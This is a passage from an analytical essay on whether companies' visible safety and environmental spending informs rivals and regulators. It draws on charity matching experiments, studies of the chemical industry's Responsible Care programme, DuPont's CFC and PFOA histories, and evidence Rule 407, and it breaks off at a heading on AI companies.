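*How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* (Karlan and List, 2014) reports an experiment with TechnoServe, a charity that helps farmers and small businesses in poor countries. In January 2010, TechnoServe wrote to 61,483 households that had never given to it, offering a match of two dollars for every dollar donated. The only difference between the letters was that half named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the matching donor and half kept the donor anonymous.

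About 11 in every 1,000 households gave when the letter named the foundation, compared with 9 when it did not. The charity received 41 cents per letter instead of 29. The average gift among donors did not differ significantly.

The match was the same in both offers, so the difference can't be explained by giving being cheaper or the fundraising target being closer. People may have taken the donor's name as a sign that TechnoServe was worth supporting, but they may also have wanted to be associated with a famous donor, or have suspected that the anonymous offer was a marketing trick.

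Karlan and List found that naming the foundation added about 27 cents per letter among households that had previously given to one of two anti-poverty charities the foundation had also supported. For everyone else it added about 7 cents, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a separate survey of 1,000 Americans, 43 per cent of donors to international poverty charities knew what kinds of causes the foundation supported, compared with 28 per cent of other people. Naming the foundation may therefore have raised giving most among people who knew that it understood the field.

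The effect also outlasted the matching offer. Over the following months, households that had seen the name made about 6 further gifts per 1,000, compared with 4 for the others. This suggests that the name improved their opinion of the charity, because a wish to be like Bill Gates would probably fade sooner.

Neither clue is conclusive, because anti-poverty donors may care more about TechnoServe's work and respond more to any encouragement, and people who have given once often give again. Karlan and List concluded in the 2014 version that the match worked "primarily" as a signal of quality. In the version published in 2020, they call the results consistent with such a signal and do not rule out other explanations, which is a fairer reading.

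In this experiment, the identity of the giver mattered even when the money was the same. Likewise, B should learn more from a safety programme at a company known for careful testing than from an equally expensive one at a company that rarely looks for problems.

### Village leaders who gave first

Jack and Recalde (2015), in *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested leaders whom the followers already knew. In 2011, they held meetings in 52 rural communities in Bolivia. Each community had an elected, unpaid president who organised collective work and dealt with the municipal government. About a dozen residents attended each meeting and earned 45 bolivianos, roughly a day's farm wage, mostly for filling in a questionnaire. The researchers then asked them to contribute money for environmental books for the local school, which cost 10 bolivianos each.

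In some sessions, everyone gave privately. In others, either the president or a randomly chosen resident announced a gift first, and the rest then gave behind a partition. Each community held two sessions at once under different rules, so the researchers could compare people from the same place.

Sessions in which the president went first raised about 9 bolivianos more, an increase of around 20 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 5. A randomly chosen leader made no detectable difference to the total.

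Much of the extra money came from the presidents. They gave 14 bolivianos on average when they led, while their followers gave 7.8, the same as people in the private sessions. But followers reacted in opposite ways to generous and ungenerous presidents. Compared with people in the private sessions, they were 15 percentage points more likely to give at least 10 bolivianos if the president had done so, and 18 points less likely if the president had given less. A small visible safety budget at A might likewise lead B to spend less than if it had seen nothing. The presidents chose their own gifts, though, so part of this pattern may come from other differences between the sessions.

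To test whether the leader's gift conveyed information, Jack and Recalde let half of the participants, always including the leader, look through the books for five minutes beforehand. Those who had seen the books should have had less to learn from another person's gift. Followers who had not seen them reacted more strongly to the president's gift, particularly when it was small. But followers who had seen the books also moved their own gifts towards the president's. When leaders were chosen at random, the pattern did not fit signalling at all.

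Information about the books therefore probably isn't the whole explanation. It could still matter more than the test suggests, because the president might know things you can't learn from five minutes with a book, such as whether the teacher would use it. The followers who hadn't seen the books also didn't know that the leader had seen them.

The need to reach a distant target can't explain much here, because 10 bolivianos bought a book regardless of what others gave. Fear of punishment is also unlikely, because followers gave in private. Reciprocity and status both remain possible. Randomly chosen leaders who resembled the presidents in schooling, wealth and a few other respects had about as much influence as the presidents. This may mean that people follow those with high standing, or that they trust an educated neighbour's opinion of a book. If B copied the most admired company in its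 industry, it would be similarly hard to tell whether B was following the company's standing or trusting its judgement.

### Spending outright or promising to match

The money for the Florida computers was already there, whereas the Gates Foundation's money depended on what others gave. In standard theory, the conditional offer should raise more, because donors can't rely on a gift that arrives only if they give too. But Krasteva and Saboury cite three field experiments that compared the two directly. In these, unconditional gifts raised donations, and matching offers had little or no effect. One team also found that unconditional gifts worked better in the field than in the laboratory, where players know what the project is worth to them and so have less to learn from a gift.

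Krasteva and Saboury explain this with a model in which a charity knows whether its quality is high or low and asks a rich donor for either an outright gift or a matching offer. The rich donor can pay to investigate the charity before giving. The other donors see the form and size of the gift, but not whether the rich donor investigated.

If the rich donor always knows the charity's quality and there are many other donors, every charity asks for a matching gift, because the size of the offer reveals the quality anyway and a match discourages free-riding. If the rich donor never investigates, good and poor charities raise the same amount.

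When the rich donor investigates only some of the time, other donors can learn about a charity's quality from whether the gift is outright or matching. In the equilibria where charities use outright gifts, good charities ask for them more often than low-quality ones. An outright gift costs the charity some later donations, because others free-ride on it. A good charity can accept that loss to show its quality, but a low-quality charity that asks for an outright gift risks being exposed by an investigation. Donors therefore have reason to think better of a charity with an outright gift than of one with a matching offer.

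A matching offer can still raise donations when a well-known donor makes it. In a second experiment, Karlan and List sent letters to 52,988 past supporters of TechnoServe. Letters offering a match from the Gates Foundation brought in 28 cents each, compared with 15 cents for letters with no match. This difference combines the effect of the foundation's name with the effect of the match itself, which added two dollars to each dollar given.

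Company A has the same choice when it drafts a safety commitment. With the figures from the first example, it could run its $10 million programme regardless of what B does, or make a binding promise to run it if B runs one too.

| A's net result, millions of dollars | Danger large | Danger small |
|---|---|---|
| A spends outright and B follows | +14 | −8 |
| A spends outright and B does nothing | +2 | −9 |
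| A promises to match and B accepts | +14 | −8 |
| A promises to match, B refuses and A keeps its money | 0 | 0 |

If the danger is small, A loses by spending outright, no matter what B does. B can therefore learn from the spending even if A never expected a response. B can learn as much from a promise only if A expects B to accept it. If A expects B to refuse, the promise costs A nothing whether the danger is large or small, and A may make it just for the publicity.

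The promise prevents free-riding better than outright spending does. In the earlier case, where the danger is large but a second programme saves each company only 7 million, if A spends outright, B does better by not following. If A spends only when B does, B gains 9 million by accepting and nothing by refusing, provided A would keep its money if B refused.

That is hard to believe when the danger is large, because A would gain 2 million by running its programme alone. B could refuse, wait for A to give in, and save 12 million without paying anything.

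Krasteva and Saboury expect matching offers to suit established charities, which have little need to convince donors, and outright gifts to suit good charities that are still unknown. By the same reasoning, A should spend outright if B doubts the danger. A promise makes more sense if B already believes the danger is real but would rather let A pay.

### Rivals are not donors

Like the donors in the models, the givers in these experiments were not competitors. Followers had no reason to think the leader wanted to hold them back, so they probably trusted what they saw more than a competitor would. They also risked little money by being wrong, since the largest gift in Florida was $250 and nobody in Bolivia gave more than 40 bolivianos.

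Competition also changes the choice between spending and promising. Suppose that, as in the earlier game with rivalry, a company that runs a programme alone loses 2.5 million dollars of business. A would now lose half a million dollars by acting alone against a large danger. This makes spending outright less attractive and A's promise more credible, because B can now believe that A will do nothing unless B joins.

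But A also has more to gain from breaking its word. If B started its programme and A secretly did nothing, A would be 14.5 million better off, compared with 9 million if it kept the promise. A Florida donor with a refund guarantee could get the money back if the others didn't pay, but B cannot recover a lost product launch, so it would need to inspect A's work while both programmes were under way. The two companies could make this easier by spending in stages, with each checking the other's progress before paying for the next stage.

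## Statistical studies of voluntary safety and environmental programmes

Competing companies have run joint safety programmes for decades, and regulators' records let economists compare the companies that joined with those that stayed out. The best-known example is Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's main trade association launched in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

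The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. It listed more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the pollution code by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year. The association did not require outside checks and had never expelled a member for falling short.

Outsiders could easily see whether a company was a member, but not how well it ran its plants. In the case of A and B, the hidden fact is a danger that both companies share. The chemical studies are therefore a better test of whether visible effort is a reliable sign of a company's own safety than of whether it can warn a rival.

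### Which companies joined

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which American factories report emissions of listed chemicals. Their data cover 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty, and each firm's score was an average over its plants.

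In 1990, 130 of these firms were members. The table applies King and Lenox's estimates to firms that are average in all respects but one. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. The figures for name recognition come from a survey of business students in New York.

| Firm | Chance of being a member in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Average in every respect | 3% |
| Plants one standard deviation dirtier than predicted | 5% |
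| Branch of the industry one standard deviation dirtier | 9% |
| Workforce one standard deviation larger | 9% |
| Name or brand known to every student asked | 25% |

Members' plants were only slightly dirtier than predicted. King and Lenox's figures imply that the average member was dirtier than the average non-member by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member would be dirtier than a randomly chosen non-member about 58 times in 100, so anyone who took membership as a sign of a clean company would have been wrong slightly more often than right.

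In Spence's hiring example, the more able workers get the education that signals their ability. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier firms might be the ones to join a voluntary programme, because they have more to learn from other members and can point to their membership after an accident as evidence that they took care. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which could explain part of the gap.

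Company A also spends more readily when it knows of a large danger, so the pattern slightly resembles A's programme. But the firms that joined had problems at their own plants, which gave rivals little reason to worry about other plants. Firms in dirtier branches also joined more often, but everyone in the industry already knew which branches those were.

### Pollution after joining

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The average non-member's yearly cut was about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than before, while the average member's was only about 2 points larger.

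These figures alone can't show that the programme made members careless, because members differed from non-members from the start. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm with itself in other years, which removes any constant difference between firms. The gap between members and non-members after 1990 was no longer statistically significant. But this method estimates the programme's effect only from firms that joined or left during those years, and few did.

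Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with the problem differently. They studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, and looked for instrumental variables, which here are factors that would push a firm to join without directly changing pollution at the plant in question. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper or more useful for the whole company. That makes Dow's plant in Louisiana more likely to belong to a member, although nothing has changed there. Their other instruments include whether the firm belonged to the trade association before the programme began.

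On average, plants owned by members emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Emissions across the sample fell by 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of that decline.

The method would fail if Dow applied lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana. But this bias would make members look cleaner than they should, so it can't explain why they looked dirtier. A bias in the other direction is also possible if, for example, companies that belonged to the association before 1989 had older plants.

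The size of the effect is uncertain. In the draft, which used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee, the average increase was only 3 to 5 per cent. The main estimate was compatible with a change ranging from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce members' pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that the programme increased it.

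In their draft, before correcting for which firms joined, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that members' plants were about 20 per cent more polluting than otherwise similar ones. Most of that gap seems to come from the kind of firm that joined. Someone judging the programme has to remove this effect, but a rival reading membership as a signal should leave it in, because the rival wants to know what a member's plants are like, whether or not the programme made them that way.

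### Accidents and outside auditors

Pollution may be the wrong measure for a company worried about disasters. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found a more favourable result using similar data on 2,963 plants. Their instrumental variables were pollution rules that pushed firms to join the programme but should not have affected accidents. Using these, they estimated that membership lowered accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69 per cent. When they matched members' plants with similar-looking plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 per 100, or about 15 per cent on the same baseline.

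Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data, so it would understate the benefit if firms with more dangerous plants were more likely to join. The larger estimate could be too high if pollution rules led firms to install new equipment that also prevented accidents. Even so, both methods suggest that membership made plants safer. Perhaps members took accidents more seriously than routine emissions because an accident can stop production and damage the whole industry's reputation.

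The association later added independent audits. It announced the change in 2002, launched certification in 2005 and required every member to complete an audit by the end of 2007, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing safety and pollution and could show progress. The rules did not require a specific level of emissions.

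The published version of that study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically significant evidence that emissions at members' plants changed more after 2005 than emissions elsewhere in the industry. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

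The second study could easily have missed a real improvement because accidents are so rare. It had 10,315 yearly records. If roughly 4 plants in 100 had an accident each year and a third of the plants belonged to members, even a 40 per cent fall in accidents after certification would have had only about an even chance of being statistically significant.

The auditors also had less left to change. The 2013 draft cites an estimate that US laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Non-members therefore had to do most of what members did, so membership revealed less about a company than before.

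### Certificates for buyers and reports to regulators

The association modelled its audits on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A company with an ISO 14001 certificate has shown an outside auditor that it sets environmental goals, trains staff and reviews its performance. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, point out that a company can do all this without a certificate. They treat certification as a separate, public act, and argue that companies seek it when buyers would otherwise struggle to check on them, for example because they are far away or abroad.

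If they are right, B could easily misread A's new certificate. A might have had the same management system for years and applied for the certificate only because it had started exporting. B would then learn something about A's customers but nothing new about the danger.

The evidence on whether certified plants are cleaner is mixed. According to Vidovic and colleagues, King and his co-authors found that a certificate was mainly a sign to outsiders of a company's efforts to improve its management system, and was not linked to lower emissions. But the two studies that Vidovic and colleagues consider most systematic, one by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash and one by Michael Toffel, found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. Those two studies suggest that outside audits can help even if the results stay private.

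A company can send a more costly signal by reporting its own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studies a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy that reduces penalties for companies that monitor their own compliance and disclose the violations they find. The paper contrasts this policy with programmes that regulators have designed to cost almost nothing to join. The EPA told companies considering WasteWise, its waste-reduction programme, that they could decide how much time and money to invest. Another EPA programme gave its members press-release templates and motivational posters. A company that had achieved nothing could join such a programme as easily as a careful one.

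Toffel and Short found that, on average, facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. They found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records, but no such evidence among those with poor records. Regulators seem to have interpreted the disclosures sensibly, combining them with what they already knew about each facility.

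Facilities chose whether to disclose, so some of the improvement may have come from managers who had already decided to do better. That would weaken the case for the policy, but disclosure would be no less useful as a sign of good management.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators went further than the chemical companies. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates their plants on site and shares its ratings among them. An operator therefore doesn't have to infer how safe another operator's plant is from its spending.

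King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute and believed it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Rees also explained why the chemical industry might find it hard to copy. There were few nuclear operators, and regulation limited competition between them, so one operator had less to gain from another's safety costs. The institute also had the support of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and the commission sent inspectors and in one case ordered a shutdown.

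It is hard to measure how much of the improvement came from the institute. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe in their earlier draft that in concentrated industries, nearly all firms usually adopt such a programme at the same time. This leaves no outsiders for comparison. Regulators and operators were also reacting to the same accident, so nuclear plants might have become safer without the institute.

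If plants improve faster after a bad rating, that doesn't show the rating caused the improvement, because plants that do badly one year often do better the next anyway. King and Lenox found that the dirtiest firms in the chemical industry improved fastest, and suggested that one reason was that an accidental release one year might not happen again the next. To measure the effect of the ratings, a researcher would need to compare the rated plants with similar plants that had performed just as badly but received no rating.

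### Do rivals follow?

Companies in the same industry often improve together without copying each other, because they face the same laws, customers and bad news. When non-members of Responsible Care sped up their pollution cuts after 1990, they may have been responding to the members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme drew public attention to the companies that had stayed out. New regulation could also have led to the faster cuts, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

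Rivals had reason to care about each other's safety. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its own regulatory body. Joint safety programmes are therefore worth having for reputation alone. Nash notes in a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes that such programmes arise in industries that citizens and governments see as unsafe or untrustworthy. But a body that protects companies from the effects of each other's accidents also reduces the pressure on them to improve.

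Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019) compared what companies did after a competitor's shareholders narrowly passed or narrowly rejected a proposal on corporate social responsibility, which includes environmental and social policies. The outcome of such a close vote is close to random, so a company where 50.5 per cent of votes favour a proposal should be much like one where 49.5 per cent do, and their competitors should be alike too. The study found that competitors of companies where a proposal had passed went on to adopt similar practices.

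This is good evidence that one company's commitment can change what its rivals do, at least when the vote is close. It doesn't show why they followed, because a rival could have adopted the same practices for any of several reasons. It may have learned from the vote that investors wanted such policies, or from the company's experience that the policies cost less than it had feared. It may also have learned nothing and just worried about losing customers to a company with a better reputation.

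The result of a close vote is effectively random, so managers at companies where a proposal just passed should, on average, know no more about any danger than managers at companies where one just failed. This makes the comparison fair, but a rival that understood it would learn nothing about the danger from the result of the vote. To study a leader that spends because of what it knows, researchers need companies that choose for themselves whether to spend, and the comparison is then no longer fair.

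Researchers could compare two kinds of rival. Suppose company A pays for extra safeguards on a chemical process. One rival uses the same process but sells to different customers, and another sells to A's customers but uses a different process. If the first also adds safeguards, it probably took A's spending as a warning, but if only the second does, it is more likely to be competing for reputation.

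Companies may also respond to outsiders' ratings of their competitors. The Society Pages, a sociology website, describes a study in which Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley compared environmental ratings with actual pollution at thousands of public companies. They found that ratings affected both the rated companies and their peers, which the site attributes to peer pressure. Peers might also be preparing to be rated themselves.

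### What verification changes

King and Lenox concluded from Responsible Care that a voluntary programme may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate members and punish those that cheat. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King adds that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The chemical industry's certification brought in outsiders, but they audited management systems, and the studies found no measurable improvement. The nuclear institute could evaluate a plant directly and call on a regulator that could close it.

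In the earlier example, A knows that the danger is small and fakes a safety programme, which earns A half a million if B is deceived. An auditor who checked only that A had a safety department and written procedures would not detect the deception.

An auditor who traced the money might expose A's trick before B responds. If the chance of that is more than 50 per cent, A no longer gains from the trick. If A also faces a penalty of 4 million for being caught, a 10 per cent chance is enough. An industry that can punish false claims therefore needs far fewer inspections than one that relies on embarrassment.

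Once B can be sure that A has spent the money, it can again use that spending as evidence, provided A has no rivalry gain. But B still wouldn't know whether both companies faced the danger or only A did. An inspector who sees inside both companies, as the nuclear institute's staff do, could answer that directly.

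## Company records: what firms knew and what they showed

American courts let each side in a lawsuit demand the other's documents before trial. Researchers can later use those documents to compare what a company knew privately with what it let others see.

Nobody sues a company that finds a danger and removes it in time, so court records can show how and why a company hid a danger, but not how often companies hide dangers. Historians can partly correct for this by studying companies that removed dangers in time, though they often depend on what managers chose to tell them.

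### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1988, the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Two chemists had proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. Soon afterwards, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) trace what the company did next, partly from interviews with its officials.

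| | What the public science showed | What DuPont knew from its own work | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Expected ozone loss of 2 to 4 per cent, less than earlier estimates | Possible substitutes were too toxic or too expensive | Stopped funding research on substitutes |
| 1986 | A hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, with its cause in dispute | Growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss | Supported a limit on world production |
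| March 1988 | Ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent | Substitutes would take about five years | Announced that it would stop making CFCs |

DuPont had little private information about the danger of CFCs. Its 1986 assessment used models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report, so a rival with a few atmospheric scientists could have repeated it. DuPont knew more than its rivals about its own progress on substitutes and what it stood to earn from them. CFCs had become cheap and barely profitable, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that price as long as they could buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs.

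When DuPont came out for a worldwide limit on CFCs in 1986, European producers feared that it had made a technical breakthrough. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's progress as limited, so the Europeans seem to have overestimated its lead. They reluctantly accepted a limit in 1987, but only one that left room for some growth.

DuPont's decision to stop production came suddenly. In February 1988, three senators reminded the company of its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. On 15 March, an international panel of scientists reported the ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced the phase-out. The panel's only industry member was a DuPont scientist, who had probably seen the findings take shape before Heckert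 wrote his letter, but the company changed its position only after the findings were public.

A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true, because DuPont had already worked out in 1986 where its profits would come from. Its promise from the 1970s probably mattered too. DuPont had given up nothing by making the promise, which gave no information about the danger, but breaking it after the panel had reported would have been embarrassing.

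### Who followed DuPont

Heckert asked other producers to join DuPont in phasing out CFCs. The British producer ICI was unimpressed, and one of its managers said it had long been clear that the most damaging CFCs would eventually disappear. DuPont's head of external affairs had argued for a quick announcement because he expected other producers to withdraw first if DuPont waited. If he was right, the rivals were reacting to the same scientific report and learned little about the danger from DuPont's announcement.

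By August, the head of the industry's lobbying group was saying that new compounds were "the way to go", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. But governments set the deadline that bound all the producers. A 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol, had called for CFC production to fall by half, and in 1990 its members agreed to end production by 2000.

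DuPont's customers learned more from the announcement, because they now knew that their supply of CFCs would run out. Electronics companies, which used CFCs to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning rather than wait for DuPont's substitute, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

An earlier case shows how quickly companies can follow one another when their customers care. In 1975, Johnson Wax announced at a well-attended press conference that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosol cans. Other large makers of consumer products did the same, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk. Johnson Wax knew no more about the atmosphere than its competitors, who probably followed because shoppers were already worried and other propellants were available.

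### A message to the regulator

A company can also spend on safety to show a government that stricter rules would be affordable. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) describes a government that wants to tighten a rule only if complying is cheap, and companies that know the cost when the government does not. A company with an advantage in using the cleaner technology may do more than the law requires so that the government concludes compliance is cheap and imposes the tougher rule on its rivals as well.

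Suppose a cleaner process costs firm A either 4 million or 12 million dollars, and costs its rival B more in either case. A tougher rule would move 10 million dollars of business from B to A. If A adopts the process early and the government responds with the rule, A gains 6 million at the lower cost and loses 2 million at the higher one. The government can therefore trust A's early adoption as evidence that the cost is low. B should conclude that a rule is coming and prepare for it, but it has learned nothing new about the danger.

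This fits the events of 1988 quite well. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called DuPont's announcement "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. Six months later he called for a complete phase-out of CFCs. DuPont also wanted its rivals under the same rule, having seen an earlier one cover only some competitors. After the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, European producers kept selling for that use, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market.

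But Thomas had the panel's report too, and he had been worried about the ozone layer since 1986, so he might have called for a phase-out anyway. DuPont's announcement was also weaker than the action in Denicolò's model, because it gave no date for ending production and DuPont kept selling CFCs.

DuPont also could not control how the government responded to its message. Congress taxed the extra profits producers would make as CFCs became scarce, and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont was counting on. Companies that show regulators safety is affordable may get stricter rules than they wanted.

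### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont handled another chemical, PFOA, very differently in the same years. From 1951, its West Virginia plant used PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon, and released PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use internal documents from later lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew.

By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical built up in the body and did not break down. In 1981, its supplier, 3M, passed on a study in which the fetuses of exposed rats developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers and found such defects in two. It moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or nearby residents. In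 1984, employees quietly tested tap water from the surrounding area and found PFOA.

That May, DuPont's senior managers met to choose between stopping, continuing as before, and continuing with an incinerator to destroy the waste. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales value at $18.8 million in 1984. DuPont chose to continue without it and more than doubled production.

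They estimate that this decision did at least $369 million of harm to local people's health, again in 1984 values. DuPont eventually paid more than a billion dollars, mostly decades later. At the 9.8 per cent interest rate of 1984, the $474 million or so that it agreed to pay around 2005 was worth about $67 million at the time of the meeting, and the $670 million settlement of 2017 only about $31 million, for a total of roughly $100 million. A manager who cared only about profit would therefore have built the incinerator only if the chance of being caught was above 19 per cent. A lower interest rate changes this threshold little, because at 7 per cent the cost of the incinerator and the value of the penalties both roughly double.

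Shapira and Zingales think managers would have put the chance of being caught below 19 per cent. DuPont was caught because a farmer whose cattle had died happened to find a lawyer who knew the chemical industry, managers wrote careless emails, a West Virginia court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring, and the lawyers used settlement money to pay for a study of about 65,000 people. If each had an even chance, all four would happen about 6 per cent of the time. This probably understates the risk of being caught, because the truth could also have come out in other ways.

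Other evidence suggests that detection was unlikely. In 1991, the EPA offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that handed over risk information they should already have reported. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Some of the reports may have described trivial risks, but together they show that other companies besides DuPont had unreported information.

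DuPont also worked to keep the chance of detection low. One of its lawyers taught employees how to avoid leaving a paper trail. In 1991, its scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA further, but executives decided to wait until someone sued. A company that postpones such research learns less about the risk, so it has less to reveal.

Rivals could have learned nothing about PFOA from DuPont's visible conduct, because the company's reputation for caution with CFCs did not show how it handled PFOA. In 1988, DuPont was winning praise for giving up CFCs, and that same year it learned that PFOA caused cancer in animals.

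3M's behaviour is a more direct test of whether companies follow an informed leader. 3M gave DuPont its test results, warned it in 1986 to burn PFOA or send it to a commercial landfill, and stopped making the chemical in the early 2000s. DuPont responded by making PFOA itself. DuPont already knew about the danger, so it learned little from 3M's withdrawal, and most of the harm fell on people outside the company. In the example of A and B, a disaster would ruin both companies, so B has its own reason to act once it believes A. DuPont had such a reason only to the extent that it expected to be sued.

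These documents don't settle what "the company" knew. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales say the memo left out important facts, so some of the people at the meeting may have known much less than the company's doctors. Their account also relies heavily on a book by Robert Bilott, the lawyer who sued DuPont, whereas the history of DuPont's CFC decisions draws on the company's own officials. This difference in sources may explain part of the contrast between the two cases.

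### When safety spending looks like a confession

An incinerator might have made DuPont more likely to be caught, because neighbours and regulators could have asked what it was for. Suppose it doubled the chance of detection from 10 to 20 per cent, but reduced the penalties DuPont would face if caught from 100 million to 60 million dollars. The remaining 60 million would be for pollution that had already happened. DuPont's expected penalties would then rise from 10 million to 12 million dollars. On those figures, the incinerator would have left DuPont worse off even if it had been free to build and run.

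The cigarette maker Liggett faced a similar choice. James Mold, who had helped run its research, testified in a smoker's lawsuit in 1988 that the company had developed a cigarette that caused far fewer tumours in mice. He said Liggett abandoned it because selling a safer cigarette would imply that its existing ones were dangerous. Liggett answered that nobody had shown the new cigarette to be safer for people. Both accounts could be true, since a company that fears this implication has little reason to pay for studies that would show whether the new cigarette is safer.

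This fear can reverse what a safety programme signals to rivals. In the first example, A gained 14 million dollars from its programme if the danger was large and lost 8 million if it was small, provided B followed. Suppose customers now pay A an extra 9 million for a visible programme. Suppose also that, if the danger is large, it has already injured some users, who could use the programme as evidence to win 25 million from A. A would then gain 1 million by spending if the danger was small and lose 2 million if it was large. B should treat A's spending as a sign that the danger is small and inaction as a sign that it is large.

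American law tries to reduce this problem. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, covers steps taken after an injury that would have made it less likely. If a shop lays non-slip mats after a customer falls, the customer can't use the mats to prove that the shop was negligent. Someone injured by a product likewise can't use a later safety change to prove that the product was defective or needed a warning. The rule's drafters reasoned that a repair is not really an admission, since a careful owner might make one after a pure accident. They also thought people should not have to fear making things safer.

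If the rule fully protected A in the last example, the $25 million penalty would disappear. A would gain $23 million from the programme if the danger were large and $1 million if it were small, so it would run the programme either way. Users would be safer, but B still couldn't tell from the programme how large the danger was.

The protection has large gaps. It applies only to measures that a company takes after the injury in question. According to the drafters' 1997 note, in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), earlier measures are not protected, even if the company took them after it had designed or made the product. A company that acts on a bad test result before anyone is hurt, when a warning would be most useful to its rivals, therefore gets no protection. The rule also suits sudden accidents better than slow poisoning. If DuPont had installed an incinerator in 1985, someone who fell ill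 in 1984 could not have used it to prove negligence, but someone who fell ill in 1990 might have been able to.

It is also unclear what happens when a company improves safety without knowing that anyone has been injured. *Who Knew?*, by Boyko and Vacca, examines this question. An Arizona court held in 2010 that the company need not know of an injury, because it may still fear claims from people it has never heard of. That reasoning would help a company that suspects its product has done harm but cannot yet name a victim.

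Even after an injury, a court may hear about the new measure for other purposes. If the company claims a precaution was not feasible, the injured person can point out that the company has since adopted it. The government draws a similar conclusion in Denicolò's model, where doing something shows that it can be done at a reasonable cost.

Some states give manufacturers less legal protection for warnings than for repairs. In Texas, a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer that a product has a defect can be used to prove the defect, according to Texas Evidence's *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*. A manufacturer there may find it safer to fix a fault quietly than to tell its customers, and a quiet fix gives its rivals less chance to check their own products.

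The rule also does not cover the tests and memos that led a company to act. In the PFOA lawsuits, internal emails helped persuade the court to allow punitive damages. The rule does not bind anyone outside the courtroom either, so customers, journalists, regulators and investors may still read a new safety programme as a confession.

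## What AI companies make visible about safety, and what it reveals

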